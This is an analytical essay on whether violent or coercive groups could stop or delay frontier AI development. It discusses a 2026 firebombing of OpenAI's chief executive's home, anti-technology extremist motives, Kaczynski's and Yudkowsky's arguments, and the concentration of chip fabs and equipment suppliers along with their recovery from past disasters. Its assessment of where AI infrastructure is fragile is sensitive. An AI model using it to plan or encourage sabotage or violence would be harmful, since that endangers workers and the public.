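# Could violent or coercive groups halt frontier AI development, and what would stop them?

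## What frontier AI development depends on, and who might try to stop it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building the next ones. A handful of companies do most of that work, chiefly in the United States and China. Many people want it to stop, and nearly all of them want governments to stop it through laws or treaties. A very few have decided that somebody should use force instead. A non-state group (anyone acting without a government's authority, from a lone attacker to an organised movement) would face an industry with a great deal of money, equipment in many countries and police protection. Whether such a group could succeed is a separate question from whether it would be right to try, though the answer to each affects the other.

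In April 2026, US federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texas man over a firebomb attack on the San Francisco home of the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The U.S. Attorney's Office, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), alleged that he meant to kill the executive and carried a document arguing against AI and for violence against the people who run and fund it. By July, the case had only reached the point where a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

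Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at the University of Bath, thinks the attack drew attention to a trend that was already under way. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) describes a rise over about fifteen years in the number of people and networks with violent anti-technology views, most of whose attacks went unnoticed. No one knows how steep the rise is, because no one has yet compiled a comprehensive global database of such attacks, and researchers have classified many of the known ones as something else.

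### The inputs

A frontier model is a very large file of numbers. Computers adjust those numbers over weeks or months of training until the model is good at tasks such as predicting text, writing software and answering questions. To train one, a company needs chips, data centers, electricity, skilled staff, money, and technical knowledge that mostly came from others.

Fewer companies control the supply of chips than of any other input to frontier AI. Training requires enormous numbers of specialised chips, whose processing power is called compute. A few firms design these chips, even fewer own factories (called fabs) that can make the most advanced ones, and the fabs buy machinery from a small number of specialised suppliers. Interrupting production would slow the growth of compute but leave most of the existing stock in place, because chips already delivered would keep working in data centres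 across many countries.

Data centres large enough for frontier training cost so much to build that only a few companies own or rent them. But there are many such buildings, under different owners and governments, and a company that loses the use of one can try to move work to another. They also need a lot of electricity. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cites US Department of Energy figures that put data centres at about 4.4 percent of American electricity use in 2023, with a projected 6.7 to 12 percent in 2028. AI accounts for only part of this use. The paper also cites the International Energy Agency's projection that world electricity demand from data centres will more than double by 2030. Many producers supply electricity, but a large supply in one place, available soon, is scarce. This is one reason data centres cluster and their neighbours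 notice them.

Researchers with experience of training at this scale are scarce too, and a few companies employ most of them. But these researchers also change employers, found rival companies and teach newcomers. Similarly, only a few organisations can pay for a frontier training run, but they have the backing of many investors and at least two governments that regard AI as a national priority.

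Published knowledge is the most widely spread input. The main ideas behind current models are in papers that anyone can read, and several developers have released the weights of capable models (the files of numbers that make up a model) for anyone to download. No one can take back these papers and files once others have copies. But companies keep some of their methods secret, and know-how that comes from a team's habits is hard to write down.

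People call an input concentrated when few parties own it or when nothing else could do its job. In the second case, the input is a single point of failure, meaning that its loss would stop the whole system. AI development is concentrated in the first sense because there are few frontier companies. But each is trying to do what the others do, so if one were lost, the rest would keep working. It is harder to say whether anything in the chip supply is a single point of failure, and for how long.

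### Halting, delaying and harming

Arguments about "stopping AI" tend to slide between three outcomes, and much of the disagreement goes away once people say which one they mean.

A *halt* means that nobody anywhere builds more capable models, and that this lasts. A *delay* means that the world reaches a given level of capability later than it otherwise would. *Harm* means that a company loses money, time or property, or that a person suffers injury or fear, whether or not AI development as a whole is affected.

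A little notation makes the gap between the last two plain. Suppose several developers are heading for the same level of capability, and call the date on which developer *i* would arrive T_i. The world gets there on the earliest of those dates:

T = min(T_1, T_2, …, T_n)

Anything that pushes back one developer's T_i harms that developer, but it delays frontier AI only if T also moves. For example, if the leading company were three months ahead of the next, a disaster that put it out of action for a year would delay frontier AI by at most three months, because the runner-up would still arrive on schedule. If the disaster hit the runner-up instead, T would not change.

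The formula treats the dates as independent, but they aren't quite. Developers learn from one another, so losing a leader might slow its followers as well. It might also speed them up, if they hire its staff and win its customers. This second effect is called replaceability, the degree to which others would take over the work of a person, company or country that stopped. A shock to something all developers share would push back all the dates, which is why so much of the argument about delay is about chips.

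Halting frontier AI development is much harder than delaying it for a long time. Someone has to keep enforcing the halt against everyone who would gain by starting again, and the published knowledge will still be available. Governments could in principle enforce a halt with inspections and penalties, as they do (imperfectly) for nuclear material. It is hard to see how a clandestine group could, since it would have to keep finding and stopping new attempts in every country while the police there looked for its members.

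Violence might also stop development indirectly, by frightening companies into stopping or pushing a government to stop them. This is coercion, which means making someone act by force, threats or imposed losses rather than by persuasion. In the April case, the U.S. Attorney's Office said it would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an aim of changing public policy or coercing officials. Coercion depends more on politics than a direct attempt does, and less on whether the target can be replaced. An attack that delays nothing by itself could still, on this theory, lead to a halt, but it could just as well discredit the people asking for one.

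### Who might try, and by what means

The people who might attempt this differ a good deal in what they can do. A lone attacker can kill or injure someone but has little prospect of keeping up a campaign. Clandestine cells can last longer. *Stop the Machines* (Lubrano, 2025) describes anti-technology extremists as mostly leaderless, acting as individuals or small autonomous cells, which makes them harder for the police to break up. This structure presumably also makes it harder for them to coordinate anything large, or to agree to stop if a government offered concessions.

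Mass movements can bring many people onto the streets, win elections and delay planning applications for years, but they depend on public goodwill, which violence puts at risk. Insiders, meaning employees of AI companies and their suppliers, have access and knowledge that outsiders lack. Those who object have usually resigned, spoken publicly or organised among colleagues. As of April 2026, there was no documented case of an AI researcher planning or committing political violence.

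States are on the list mainly for comparison. A government can forbid a training run, seize equipment or jail an executive using lawful force, which is force used or threatened under known rules so that people can foresee and avoid it. Many people who would never condone a firebomb want lawful force to back a ban on more powerful AI. These positions are consistent, though critics sometimes say otherwise, because a penalty that anyone can avoid by obeying a published law is different from an attack by a stranger.

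Lubrano finds that some anti-technology violence has targeted infrastructure and technology companies, and some has targeted people who represent technology, including academics and chief executives. Few of the attacks have been lethal. Threats are much easier to make than attacks, which makes them hard to interpret. The Counter Extremism Project reports that the Soufan Center, a security research group, found hundreds of threatening posts online about data centres and AI, but that these made up only a small fraction of the wider discussion.

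Blockades are at the nonviolent end of the range. Protesters who sit down in front of a gate impose costs on a company, and so coerce it in the sense used here, without hurting anyone. A strike does the same and is often legal. Grouping blockades and strikes with arson as "disruption" hides the moral and legal distinctions that matter most. It also muddles the evidence, since a study showing that disruptive protest works may include no violent protests.

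### What moves them

Four motives recur: fear that AI will cause human extinction, loss of work, the local harms of data centres, and hostility to technology in general. Only fear of extinction and hostility to technology point towards a halt. Someone who has lost a job to software may want compensation or a union contract. A resident angry about noise, water or power bills wants the data centre moved elsewhere, which would not affect frontier AI development.

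Lubrano sorts the grievances by the kind of security that technology seems to threaten. The *material* dimension covers livelihoods, as with the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. The *ontological* dimension covers identity and connection, where people feel that technology comes between them, or between them and nature, and leaves them less than fully human. The *existential* dimension covers threats to humanity's survival. An April 2026 study that Lubrano cites argues that AI affects all three, through economic inequality, institutional power and people's personal lives. The study also offers a reason why anger about AI might settle on visible people and places. As the Counter Extremism Project summarises it, decisions involving AI pass through so many parties (model developers, corporate customers, public agencies, automated systems)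 that someone harmed by such a decision may not know whom to blame. Executives and data centres are easier to identify and find.

This theory concerns where grievance comes from and where it may go. It doesn't predict how often violence will follow, and could not easily do so, because hundreds of millions of people have some reason to resent or fear AI, while the alleged attackers so far are a tiny handful. Grievance alone therefore doesn't explain what separates them from everyone else.

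The existential dimension needs more care than the other two because it covers two very different groups. Lubrano places the most violent opponents of technology there, people who have given up on regulating it and want industrial society to collapse. Their anti-technology extremism, the belief that a technology must be resisted by violence, is found among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists who otherwise have little in common. Most people who fear extinction from AI don't think like this. Many of them work in technology, like it, and want one branch of it under control. They also use the word "existential", and sometimes make the same prediction as the extremists, but they want a treaty rather than societal collapse.

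*Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), also distinguishes violent extremists whose whole aim is to destroy technology, or AI in particular, from those for whom AI is one enemy among several in an ideology with other goals. The second group might attack the industry without particularly caring whether frontier AI slows down.

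Much of this thinking draws on the idea of a "mega-machine", a single technological system in which every part depends on every other. The idea is partly a moral picture of humans as cogs, but it also includes the factual claim that removing enough of the right parts would bring down the rest. The inputs to frontier AI give reason to doubt that claim. Although some are tightly linked and controlled by a few organizations, others, especially knowledge, exist in so many copies that losing any one makes no difference.

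Radical aims do not imply violent means. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a movement called Anti-Tech Revolution that proposes to dismantle the entire technological system by legal, non-violent methods. The same article treats the campaign groups Pause AI and Stop AI as expressions of genuine public concern rather than extremism. According to the Counter Extremism Project, most opposition to data centres is also lawful and concerns practical issues such as electricity prices and land.

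However, GNET cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This correlation does not show that the fear causes the support, and far more people tell surveys that violence can be justified than ever commit it.

The April 2026 study, Lubrano and the Counter Extremism Project all warn against treating a political question as a security threat (securitisation), which narrows debate and widens police powers. Their concerns are practical as well as principled. If officials treat campaigners, unions and worried residents as suspects, some of them will conclude that peaceful objection is useless, and investigators will have to search a much larger group for the few who are preparing an attack.

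## The main views and where they disagree

People who argue about whether force could stop AI mostly hold one or more of three views. A very small number think that groups outside government could stop AI development or usefully delay it. Others think such groups would fail but governments could succeed. And many of those who want AI slowed think an attack would hurt their cause. People often believe both that such groups would fail and that trying would hurt the cause, but the two beliefs need different evidence, since an attack can fail without hurting the cause.

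### That groups could stop or delay AI

Hardly anyone defends this view under their own name. Those who hold it today are mostly anti-technology extremists, who picture a mega-machine that would fail if it lost the right parts. Lubrano notes that some people online cheered the April attack on the OpenAI chief executive's home, but their approval doesn't amount to an argument for the view.

The shortage of people defending attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who did so publicly would risk their job and perhaps police attention. A reader of *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay posted before the April attack, pointed out that supporters of terrorism were unlikely to come forward to correct the essay's mistakes. Its author agreed, and admitted leaving out the best case for the other side for fear of being quoted out of context.

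So the case has to come from its parts. It has four premises. None is absurd, but each supports less than the conclusion needs.

1. A few facilities matter a great deal. This is true of the factories that make advanced chips. But it doesn't follow that an outsider could put them out of action, or that AI development would stop if someone did.

2. Fear drives people and money away. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, notes in *Beyond Misuse* (2026) that animal-rights extremists intimidated university researchers from the 1980s to the 2000s and drove some of them out of their field. The field carried on without them, though. AI companies can also pay for protection, and for replacements, on a scale that few university departments could.

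3. Machine-breaking has delayed technologies before. The best evidence comes from the Swing riots of 1830–32, when English farm workers attacked the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Voth and Caprettini (2017), in *Rage Against the Machines*, a working paper that they revised in 2019, found that parishes at an average distance from a riot later adopted 42 percent more labour-saving machinery than parishes that had one. But this compares some parishes with others, so it cannot show that England as a whole mechanised later. A new AI model needs to be built in only one place. When Caprettini and Voth published the paper in a journal in 2020, they left the result out.

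4. Delay has value. If the extra time went into safety research or a treaty, even a few months might matter. But the value of a delay depends on what people do with it, and an attack that cost campaigners their friends in government would buy time while making it harder to use.

Someone who granted all four premises would still have an argument only for some delay, not for a halt.

The best-known relative of this argument is Ted Kaczynski's case against industrial technology as a whole. Kaczynski, a former mathematician, killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen reconstructs the reasoning in *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019). Reduced to its main steps, it runs:

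1. Industrial technology makes people live in ways they did not evolve for, and takes away their control over their own lives.
2. Nobody can reform it, because people who hold back lose out to people who don't.
3. If it continues, intelligent machines will either wipe people out or leave them living like domestic animals.
4. So the whole system must go, by any means and whatever suffering that causes.

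Moen objects that Kaczynski counts only the harms of technology. Global life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century, yet Kaczynski gives this almost no weight. Moen thinks this omission rests on a double standard that Kaczynski never argues for, in which people can bear disease stoically because it is part of nature, but harms from technology are intolerable.

Someone who fears only AI can reject most of this argument and still accept its second step, that whoever holds back loses out. But that step counts against sabotage, because it implies that a country that lost its AI industry to attackers would fall behind while its rivals carried on. Kaczynski answered that a collapse in the United States would throw the whole world economy into crisis and give revolutionaries elsewhere their chance. This is a lot to assume, especially for a writer who also held that no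 society can predict or control its own development.

Sympathy for Kaczynski's diagnosis doesn't have to extend to his method. David Skrbina, the only academic philosopher to have discussed Kaczynski's ideas in any detail before Moen, is very sympathetic to them but does not endorse the violence.

### That only governments could do it

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on technology, made an early version of this argument in *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012). The worry then was brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain, which would need enormous computing power. Branwen asked whether anyone could hold back the steady improvement of chips, and explicitly did not argue that anyone should. Branwen concluded that states could do it but small groups could not, because chip factories are easy to guard and terrorist groups are badly run, vulnerable to determined governments and unable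 to offer recruits much. Governments have armies and influence abroad, as well as milder tools such as regulation or ending research subsidies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing advocate of halting AI, applied similar reasoning to AI as a whole in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which appeared in April 2026 after the firebombing. The argument goes roughly like this:

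1. Superhuman AI built in any country would endanger people in all of them, so a halt has to hold everywhere.
2. Stopping one executive, researcher or company would not stop AI, because others would take over the work.
3. Only governments acting together could impose a rule everywhere and keep enforcing it.
4. They have done something comparable before, by slowing the spread of nuclear weapons.
5. So people who want AI halted should work for a treaty, and violence would add nothing to their chances.

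Yudkowsky's institute has drafted such a treaty, which would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. States would enforce it with lawful force, up to a conventional military strike on an illegal data centre if diplomacy failed.

The first premise also explains why Yudkowsky sees little value in partial success. Blocking one coal plant keeps its carbon dioxide out of the air, but Yudkowsky argues that if campaigners shut down 5 percent of AI research, everyone would still die, only slightly later. This argument assumes the danger is a single event that kills everyone. People who worry more about lost jobs or surveillance have good reason to value partial success, because those harms come in degrees.

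One reader disagreed with Yudkowsky, arguing that lawful local action could help even on his own terms. Shutting one leading laboratory might gain months for legislation or safety research, and a few places that acted early might persuade others to follow. Another reader replied that some local efforts help build a coalition for a global agreement, while others, including political violence, make that harder.

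Branwen's 2012 essay concedes that a transnational group might, at best, delay chip progress by years rather than decades. That seemed short when most people thought superhuman AI was decades away, but it matters more to someone who expects it within a few years. The estimate is a rough judgement with no calculation behind it, and it assumes attackers who do far better than Branwen expected any to do. Still, it means the case against such groups has to rest on whether they could cause a delay and what harm the attempt would do, not on the delay being too short to matter.

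The claim that governments *could* halt AI is weaker than the claim that groups couldn't. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked what should happen if lawmakers refuse to act. Another wrote that earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and the ozone layer had followed unmistakable harm, a frightening near miss, public horror, and a sense that nobody could win the race, and judged that none of these yet applied to AI in April 2026. If that's right, a treaty may come too late. But a government's refusal to act does not make a clandestine group any more capable. A third reader observed that defeating the US and Chinese militaries would be much harder than getting legislation passed.

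### That attempts would make things worse

*Rejecting Violence* offers eighteen short arguments that violence against AI developers would increase the danger from AI. Some repeat the point that the industry is too large and spread out to stop. The rest make a further claim, about what an attack would do to the people who want AI slowed:

1. They depend on a hearing from the public, from officials and from employees of AI companies.
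2. An attack would discredit all of them, including those who had condemned violence.
3. Governments would crack down. They would watch campaigners more closely and move decisions about AI behind closed doors, and payment companies, web hosts and venues would stop dealing with safety organisations.
4. AI companies would become more secretive, treat worried employees as security risks, and perhaps hurry, because frightened leaders want the danger over with.
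5. China's government, which does not tolerate violence by non-state groups, would refuse to deal with a movement that had used it, and so a treaty would become less likely.

If these predictions are right, an attack could delay AI a little and still leave AI's opponents further from a halt. However, the essay offers almost no evidence for them. The fourth prediction is the reverse of the claim that fear drives people away. Both could be true if some researchers left and the rest worked faster, and it is hard to say in advance which effect would be larger.

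*Rejecting Violence* predicts that a single violent act would probably brand the whole movement as extremist permanently. The April attack partly tested this prediction, and Yudkowsky wrote afterward that violence had already harmed the cause. As further evidence, he pointed to supporters of faster AI development who had been taunting campaigners for not turning violent. He argued that they would do this only if they expected to gain from an attack. But people also taunt each other for fun, and a reader pointed out that one of the posts Yudkowsky quoted was a joke made in support of Yudkowsky's argument.

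The attack doesn't seem to have permanently disgraced lawful critics of AI, at least among researchers who study political violence. Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage both wrote after it, and both stressed the difference between violent extremists and people with lawful objections to AI. But this was a single attack in which nobody was hurt. A series of attacks, or one that killed somebody, might have a very different effect.

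Another objection, from a reader of *Rejecting Violence*, is that violence would probably come from a separate faction, which would take the blame itself. Radical environmental groups have carried out arson and sabotage, and the reader thought they did little harm to mainstream climate activism. This is a fair point about a large movement that most people already understand. But the movement to halt AI is much smaller and newer, and many people may first hear of it through news of an attack.

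The prediction of a crackdown has some historical support, as does the idea that a crackdown would do damage of its own. Veilleux-Lepage draws on the sociologist Dieter Rucht's comparison of anti-nuclear movements, in which governments that talked to their opponents early and made concessions avoided the worst escalation, while those that dismissed or repressed them faced more radical opposition. In 1977, French police killed one person and wounded more than a hundred at a protest against a nuclear plant, and Rucht counts this among the cases where repression pushed peaceful movements towards sabotage. A crackdown after an attack on the AI industry could therefore hurt peaceful campaigners and produce more attackers.

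### The questions that divide them

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. Can anyone outside government disrupt the hardware? Anti-technology extremists think the system is fragile. Branwen looked at how concentrated chip production is and concluded that only a state could exploit it.

2. How long would a loss last? A very expensive attack may cause hardly any delay. The ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, reports that sabotage at a car factory in Germany in 2024 stopped production for several days and cost the company, by its own estimate, several hundred million euros. Cars aren't chips, so this can't settle the matter for AI, but it shows how far apart harm and delay can be.

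3. Would attackers be stopped? *Rejecting Violence* predicts a swift defeat for anyone who takes on states and large companies by force. A reader replied that loose terrorist cells often have advantages over a state. It probably depends on whether they need to succeed once or to keep up a campaign.

4. Does violence win concessions? A reader of Yudkowsky's essay who had reviewed the research on protest put the chance that violent protests don't work at 80 percent, but the chance that they backfire at only 40 percent. That gap matters here. Yudkowsky's case for a treaty needs only that violence fails, while the prediction that it would make things worse needs it to backfire.

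5. Could it be justified if it worked? Yudkowsky's essay mostly argues that violence would be futile, and this made at least one sympathetic reader uneasy, because it can sound as though terrorism would be fine if it were effective. When people put that to Yudkowsky directly, he denied it and pointed them to an older essay of his on why the ends don't justify the means among humans. No evidence about chips, police or public opinion could answer this question, and someone who thinks the answer is plainly no has little need of the other four.

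## Whether small groups could disrupt concentrated chip production

Among the inputs to frontier AI, chips are the best reason to think the whole system is fragile. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, each factory costs billions of dollars, and Taiwan has more of these factories than anywhere else. Branwen accepted much the same facts in 2012 but concluded that small groups could not exploit them. Some parts of that argument have held up better than others.

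### Why so few companies make advanced chips

The main reason is the price of a fab. According to figures in Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law*, a new one cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. By 2017, estimates for the next fab planned by TSMC (the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) had reached $20 billion. That is a doubling about every five years. The rise is slower than the doubling every three or four years that people in the industry used to predict, but still much faster than inflation.

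A company that can't sell enough chips to cover a bill like this has to drop out. Twenty manufacturers made chips of the old 130-nanometre generation, but only five made the 22-nanometre chips that were new in 2012. (Generations are named in nanometres, and smaller numbers are newer.) Many firms now only design chips and pay others to make them.

Larger fabs also make chips at a lower cost. Most of a fab's cost is equipment, which costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so owners want to make as many chips with it as they can. The OECD's *The chip landscape* puts the average fab for advanced processors at 72,000 wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) a month, against 47,000 for older types, and finds that the average is growing. Cheap labour doesn't help a newcomer much, because wages were already less than a tenth of costs in the newer American fabs of the early 2000s.

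A new chipmaker would also lack experience. Factories tend to make a product better and more cheaply as they make more of it, and Branwen cites a study that found this pattern in about sixty fields. Engineers who built an early computer in the 1940s found that cheap, mass-produced valves often failed less than expensive ones sold as long-lasting, because the factories had much more practice making them. A new chipmaker would spoil wafers for years while getting that practice, and the leader would keep learning in the meantime.

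Branwen concluded from this that the economics of chipmaking would keep production concentrated. That seems mostly right, but politics also influenced where fabs were built. The U.S. Commerce Department reports that the American share of world wafer production fell from 37 percent in 1990 to less than 10 percent in 2024, and blames other countries' industrial policies. Subsidies could presumably shift production again, though slowly.

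### Who makes the chips and the machines

TSMC makes chips designed by other companies, including Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. It held 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to an estimate by the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its share was 60 percent in early 2023, according to *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a Taiwanese official's survey of the industry. In the first quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue rose by about $2.1 billion while the total for the ten largest contract chipmakers rose by $1.7 billion, so the combined revenue of the other nine fell.

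These are shares of revenue from chips of every kind. For the most advanced chips, the usual figure is that Taiwan makes more than 90 percent. The U.S. Commerce Department's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide* gives this figure, and S&P Global reported that an Intel executive repeated it to American lawmakers in 2026. But the people who quote it don't seem to specify which chips count as most advanced, and Intel, which competes with TSMC, gains if lawmakers worry about Taiwan. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* chapter gave the same figure in 2023, and the industry has changed since then.

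The OECD instead counts factory capacity, and covers a wider category of chips: logic chips, which compute rather than store data, of generations below 20 nanometres. As of September 2025, Taiwan could process 1.55 million wafers of these chips a month, the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million. Taiwan therefore has at most 56 percent of this capacity worldwide. Both figures could be accurate, because Taiwan's lead is greatest in the newest generations.

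| What is measured | When | Largest shares |
|---|---|---|
| Contract chipmaking revenue, all chips (*Taiwan at the Core*) | First quarter of 2026 | TSMC 72.3%, Samsung 6.5%, SMIC (China) 5.1% |
| Advanced logic capacity, wafers a month (OECD) | September 2025 | Taiwan 1.55 million, United States 0.84 million, China 0.39 million |
| Sales of the ten largest makers of chip machinery, by company (*Taiwan at the Core*) | Third quarter of 2025 | ASML 25.1%, Applied Materials 19.4%, Lam Research 15.2%, Tokyo Electron 12.2% |
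| The same sales, by country (*Taiwan at the Core*) | Third quarter of 2025 | United States 43.7%, Netherlands 27.7%, Japan 24.1%, China 4.4% |

The market for chipmaking machinery is less concentrated overall than chipmaking, but the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. ASML sold 300 new printing machines of all types in 2025. If deliveries of extreme ultraviolet machines stopped, fabs would keep using the ones they already have, so the interruption would hold back expansion more than existing output.

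Market shares are a poor guide to fragility, though, because they describe companies and countries rather than individual fabs. The OECD's database lists 48 fabs that can make advanced logic chips. Production is also spreading. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, puts TSMC's investment in Arizona at $165 billion, and if all planned fabs are built, American capacity will rise from just over half of Taiwan's to nearly three-quarters. Intel and Samsung also had 2-nanometre products on the market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, whose products were not due until the third quarter, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

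However, the 48 fabs can rarely replace one another. The OECD finds that even fabs of the same generation often use processes that aren't interchangeable, and warns that this makes disruptions worse and limits the options for responding to them.

### Testing the argument from 2012

Branwen's essay was about brain emulation, and he treated AI written from scratch as a rival route to superhuman intelligence. He reasoned that slower chips would make AI more likely to come first, since a clever enough program might need much less hardware than a simulated brain. That makes the essay an odd source for anyone hoping to stop AI, but its discussion of fabs still matters because the AI that people built turned out to need enormous amounts of hardware.

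Branwen thought ordinary protection for a fab would cost a trivial amount compared with building and running it. Violent groups in the countries concerned do not have military weapons, so owners don't need military defences.

TSMC has even more money for security today. Its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $40.2 billion and a gross margin of 67.7 percent, which leaves about $27 billion after the direct costs of production. At that rate, an extra billion dollars a year for security would take less than 1 percent of its gross profit. Taiwan's government also has reason to help, since chips bring in about a fifth of the island's GDP. A shortage of money therefore won't be the problem, though the money could still go to the wrong things.

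Branwen also thought that terrorist groups were bad at getting what they want. They change their ideology, refuse to negotiate, fail to claim their attacks, provoke a backlash, and very rarely win. On this view, many people join for companionship and use violence to belong. Branwen added that people who turned to violence over AI would tend to be those who had most misjudged the danger, an instance of the unilateralist's curse. Radical environmentalists, with far better-documented grievances and a sympathetic public, had achieved only "petty arson & vandalism".

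Two parts of this argument now look too confident. The 2024 sabotage at a German car factory was not petty. Branwen also doubted that noticeable numbers of people would fear AI until someone had built it and it had done harm, but fear of AI has since become common, so violent people might come from a much larger group.

However, a larger pool isn't better organised just because it is larger. Lone attackers and small cells may be able to hurt someone or stop a factory for a few days, but holding back chip production would take years of coordinated work in several countries.

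Such a group would also have to survive. Branwen gives the example of al-Qaeda, which allied governments wore down in the 2000s until its leader was reduced to emailing his few remaining subordinates. Such groups do best as a loose franchise whose local members fight over local grievances. Branwen inferred that attackers might hit the industry in one country and its neighbours, but that chipmakers would rebuild elsewhere and raise output at their remaining fabs.

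In 2012, it was unclear whether chipmakers could rebuild lost fabs. TSMC's revenue had been about $14 billion in 2010, and Branwen wasn't sure that a company of that size could survive losing a fab or two. In 2026, its revenue in a single quarter is nearly three times that. Its customers are richer too. *Taiwan at the Core* cites a forecast that the nine largest cloud companies will spend about $830 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, 79 percent more than the year before. Given this demand, investors would have good reason to fund a replacement, however expensive the lost fab had been.

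Other fabs might not be able to raise their output in the meantime. TechInsights describes a shortage of advanced capacity, which suggests that factories are already busy. The OECD also points to incompatible processes, so moving a chip to another manufacturer may take a lot of redesign. So the industry would recover from a loss, but more slowly than Branwen's phrase "routes around the damage" implies.

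Branwen's last reason is that such a group could not reward its followers. Revolutionaries can promise power and good jobs after victory, but a campaign against faster chips could promise only that computers would stay as they are, and its members might never find out whether they had succeeded. This is probably the weakest part of the case. Someone who believes that AI will kill their children doesn't need any reward beyond preventing that, and a lone attacker has no followers to motivate. The argument still partly applies to a large organisation, which has to keep its members through years of arrests and disappointments.

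### Fires, floods and an earthquake

Nobody has tested how quickly the industry would recover from an attack, but past accidents and natural disasters show how it has recovered from large, sudden losses.

In July 1993, an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan cut off most of the world's supply of a resin used to package memory chips. Estimates of the share lost range from 60 percent to more than 90. About a month later, a California dealer reported that the open-market price of a megabyte of memory had risen from an average of $39 to $89. The plant took more than four months to repair, but the industry had identified plenty of alternatives to the resin within a week, according to Jim Handy, an analyst whom Branwen quotes.

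Speculators did much of the damage by rushing to buy memory chips when they heard the news. The shortage lasted until the end of 1995, but Handy says it had begun to develop before the explosion and went on so long for other reasons. It would therefore be wrong to blame one fire for two and a half years of high prices.

The price rise hit small firms and people upgrading their own machines hardest. Large computer makers mostly bought memory under long-term contracts and could expect only small increases. Even on the open market they were paying $55, up from $37 in May. In a shortage today, frontier AI companies would be among the large buyers. *Taiwan at the Core* describes how Nvidia saw capacity tightening and booked large amounts of it early. A loss of chip production might therefore hurt carmakers, phone makers and university laboratories before it slowed a frontier training run.

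The floods in Thailand in October 2011 did more lasting harm. They struck the centre of the country's hard drive industry, which made about a quarter of the world's drives. One manufacturer restarted a flooded plant that December, but others stayed closed until the following March, and drive shipments did not recover until September 2012. Prices took longer to recover. For Backblaze, a backup company that buys drives in bulk, the price per gigabyte did not return to its September 2011 level until September 2013.

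Branwen concluded from this that the floods had set back progress in cheap storage by about two years, and that progress did not then accelerate to catch up. Branwen's forecasts assumed that prices would resume their old rate of decline without recovering the lost two years, and even these proved too optimistic. They implied that a dollar would buy about 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but it bought 33.

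But the forecast was still so far off three years later that the floods were probably not the only cause. Mergers had left only three makers of hard drives, which reduced the pressure to cut prices, and many customers were switching from desktop computers to tablets. Backblaze's costs fell by 45 percent in the two years before 2011 but by only 26 percent from 2015 to 2017, long after the factories had dried out. The floods certainly caused a shortage of about a year, but it is unclear how much of the later slowdown they caused.

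The most relevant case for AI is the magnitude 7.2 earthquake that hit Taiwan in April 2024. TSMC told investors that more than 70 percent of its equipment was working again within ten hours, and all of it by the end of the third day. It scrapped some wafers and estimated its loss at about NT$3 billion, a little over US$90 million, but expected to make up most of the lost production within the quarter. Prices did not jump as they had in 1993 and 2011. TSMC prepares for earthquakes because it builds in an earthquake zone, so its recovery is better evidence of what preparation can do than of how the company would cope with a surprise.

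The Thai floods disabled more of an industry at once than a small group plausibly could, and shipments still recovered within a year. Unlike a flood, attackers can choose to try again, but the police would be looking for them and everyone else would take more care after the first attempt.

### Cheap drones

The spread of cheap drones is the best reason to think that the 2012 argument is out of date. Branwen anticipated this objection and cited the military strategist John Robb, who had predicted that drones would greatly reduce the advantage states have over small forces. If the cost of attacking falls faster than the cost of defending, fabs may no longer be easy to guard. Even with its profits, TSMC could then protect its fabs only if someone sold a defence that worked. The wartime strikes on Amazon data centres in 2026 have also made it harder to assume that commercial computing facilities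 are safe from attack.

Branwen replied that drones and similar inventions might give neither side an advantage, or might even favour states, as they had in Afghanistan. Governments and wealthy companies can buy the same technology in much larger numbers, along with surveillance and countermeasures that a small group cannot afford. Branwen presented this as a suspicion in 2012. Both attack and defence have changed a great deal since then, and it is unclear which now has the advantage.

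If drones do favour the attacker, that would undermine the claim about guarding but not the others. A cheaper weapon doesn't make a group better organised or help it survive a manhunt, and it doesn't stop a chipmaker from rebuilding or switch off the chips already in data centres. Drones may well have raised the risk that somebody does serious harm, but they have done much less to raise anyone's chances of halting frontier AI development.

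### Why states are different

Governments have armies, which small groups lack, but they have less need to use force because they can restrict exports. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and it reportedly persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar rules. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes the result as a near-total block on China's buying the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. This was possible because the supply of equipment is concentrated, with companies from those three countries accounting for more than 95 percent of sales among the ten largest suppliers.

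Even so, three rich governments, acting lawfully and controlling almost the whole market, have at best slowed China's chip industry. The Stanford chapter warned that their rules would encourage China to develop its own machines, and the sales of Naura, a Chinese supplier, rose by 42 percent in a single quarter of 2025.

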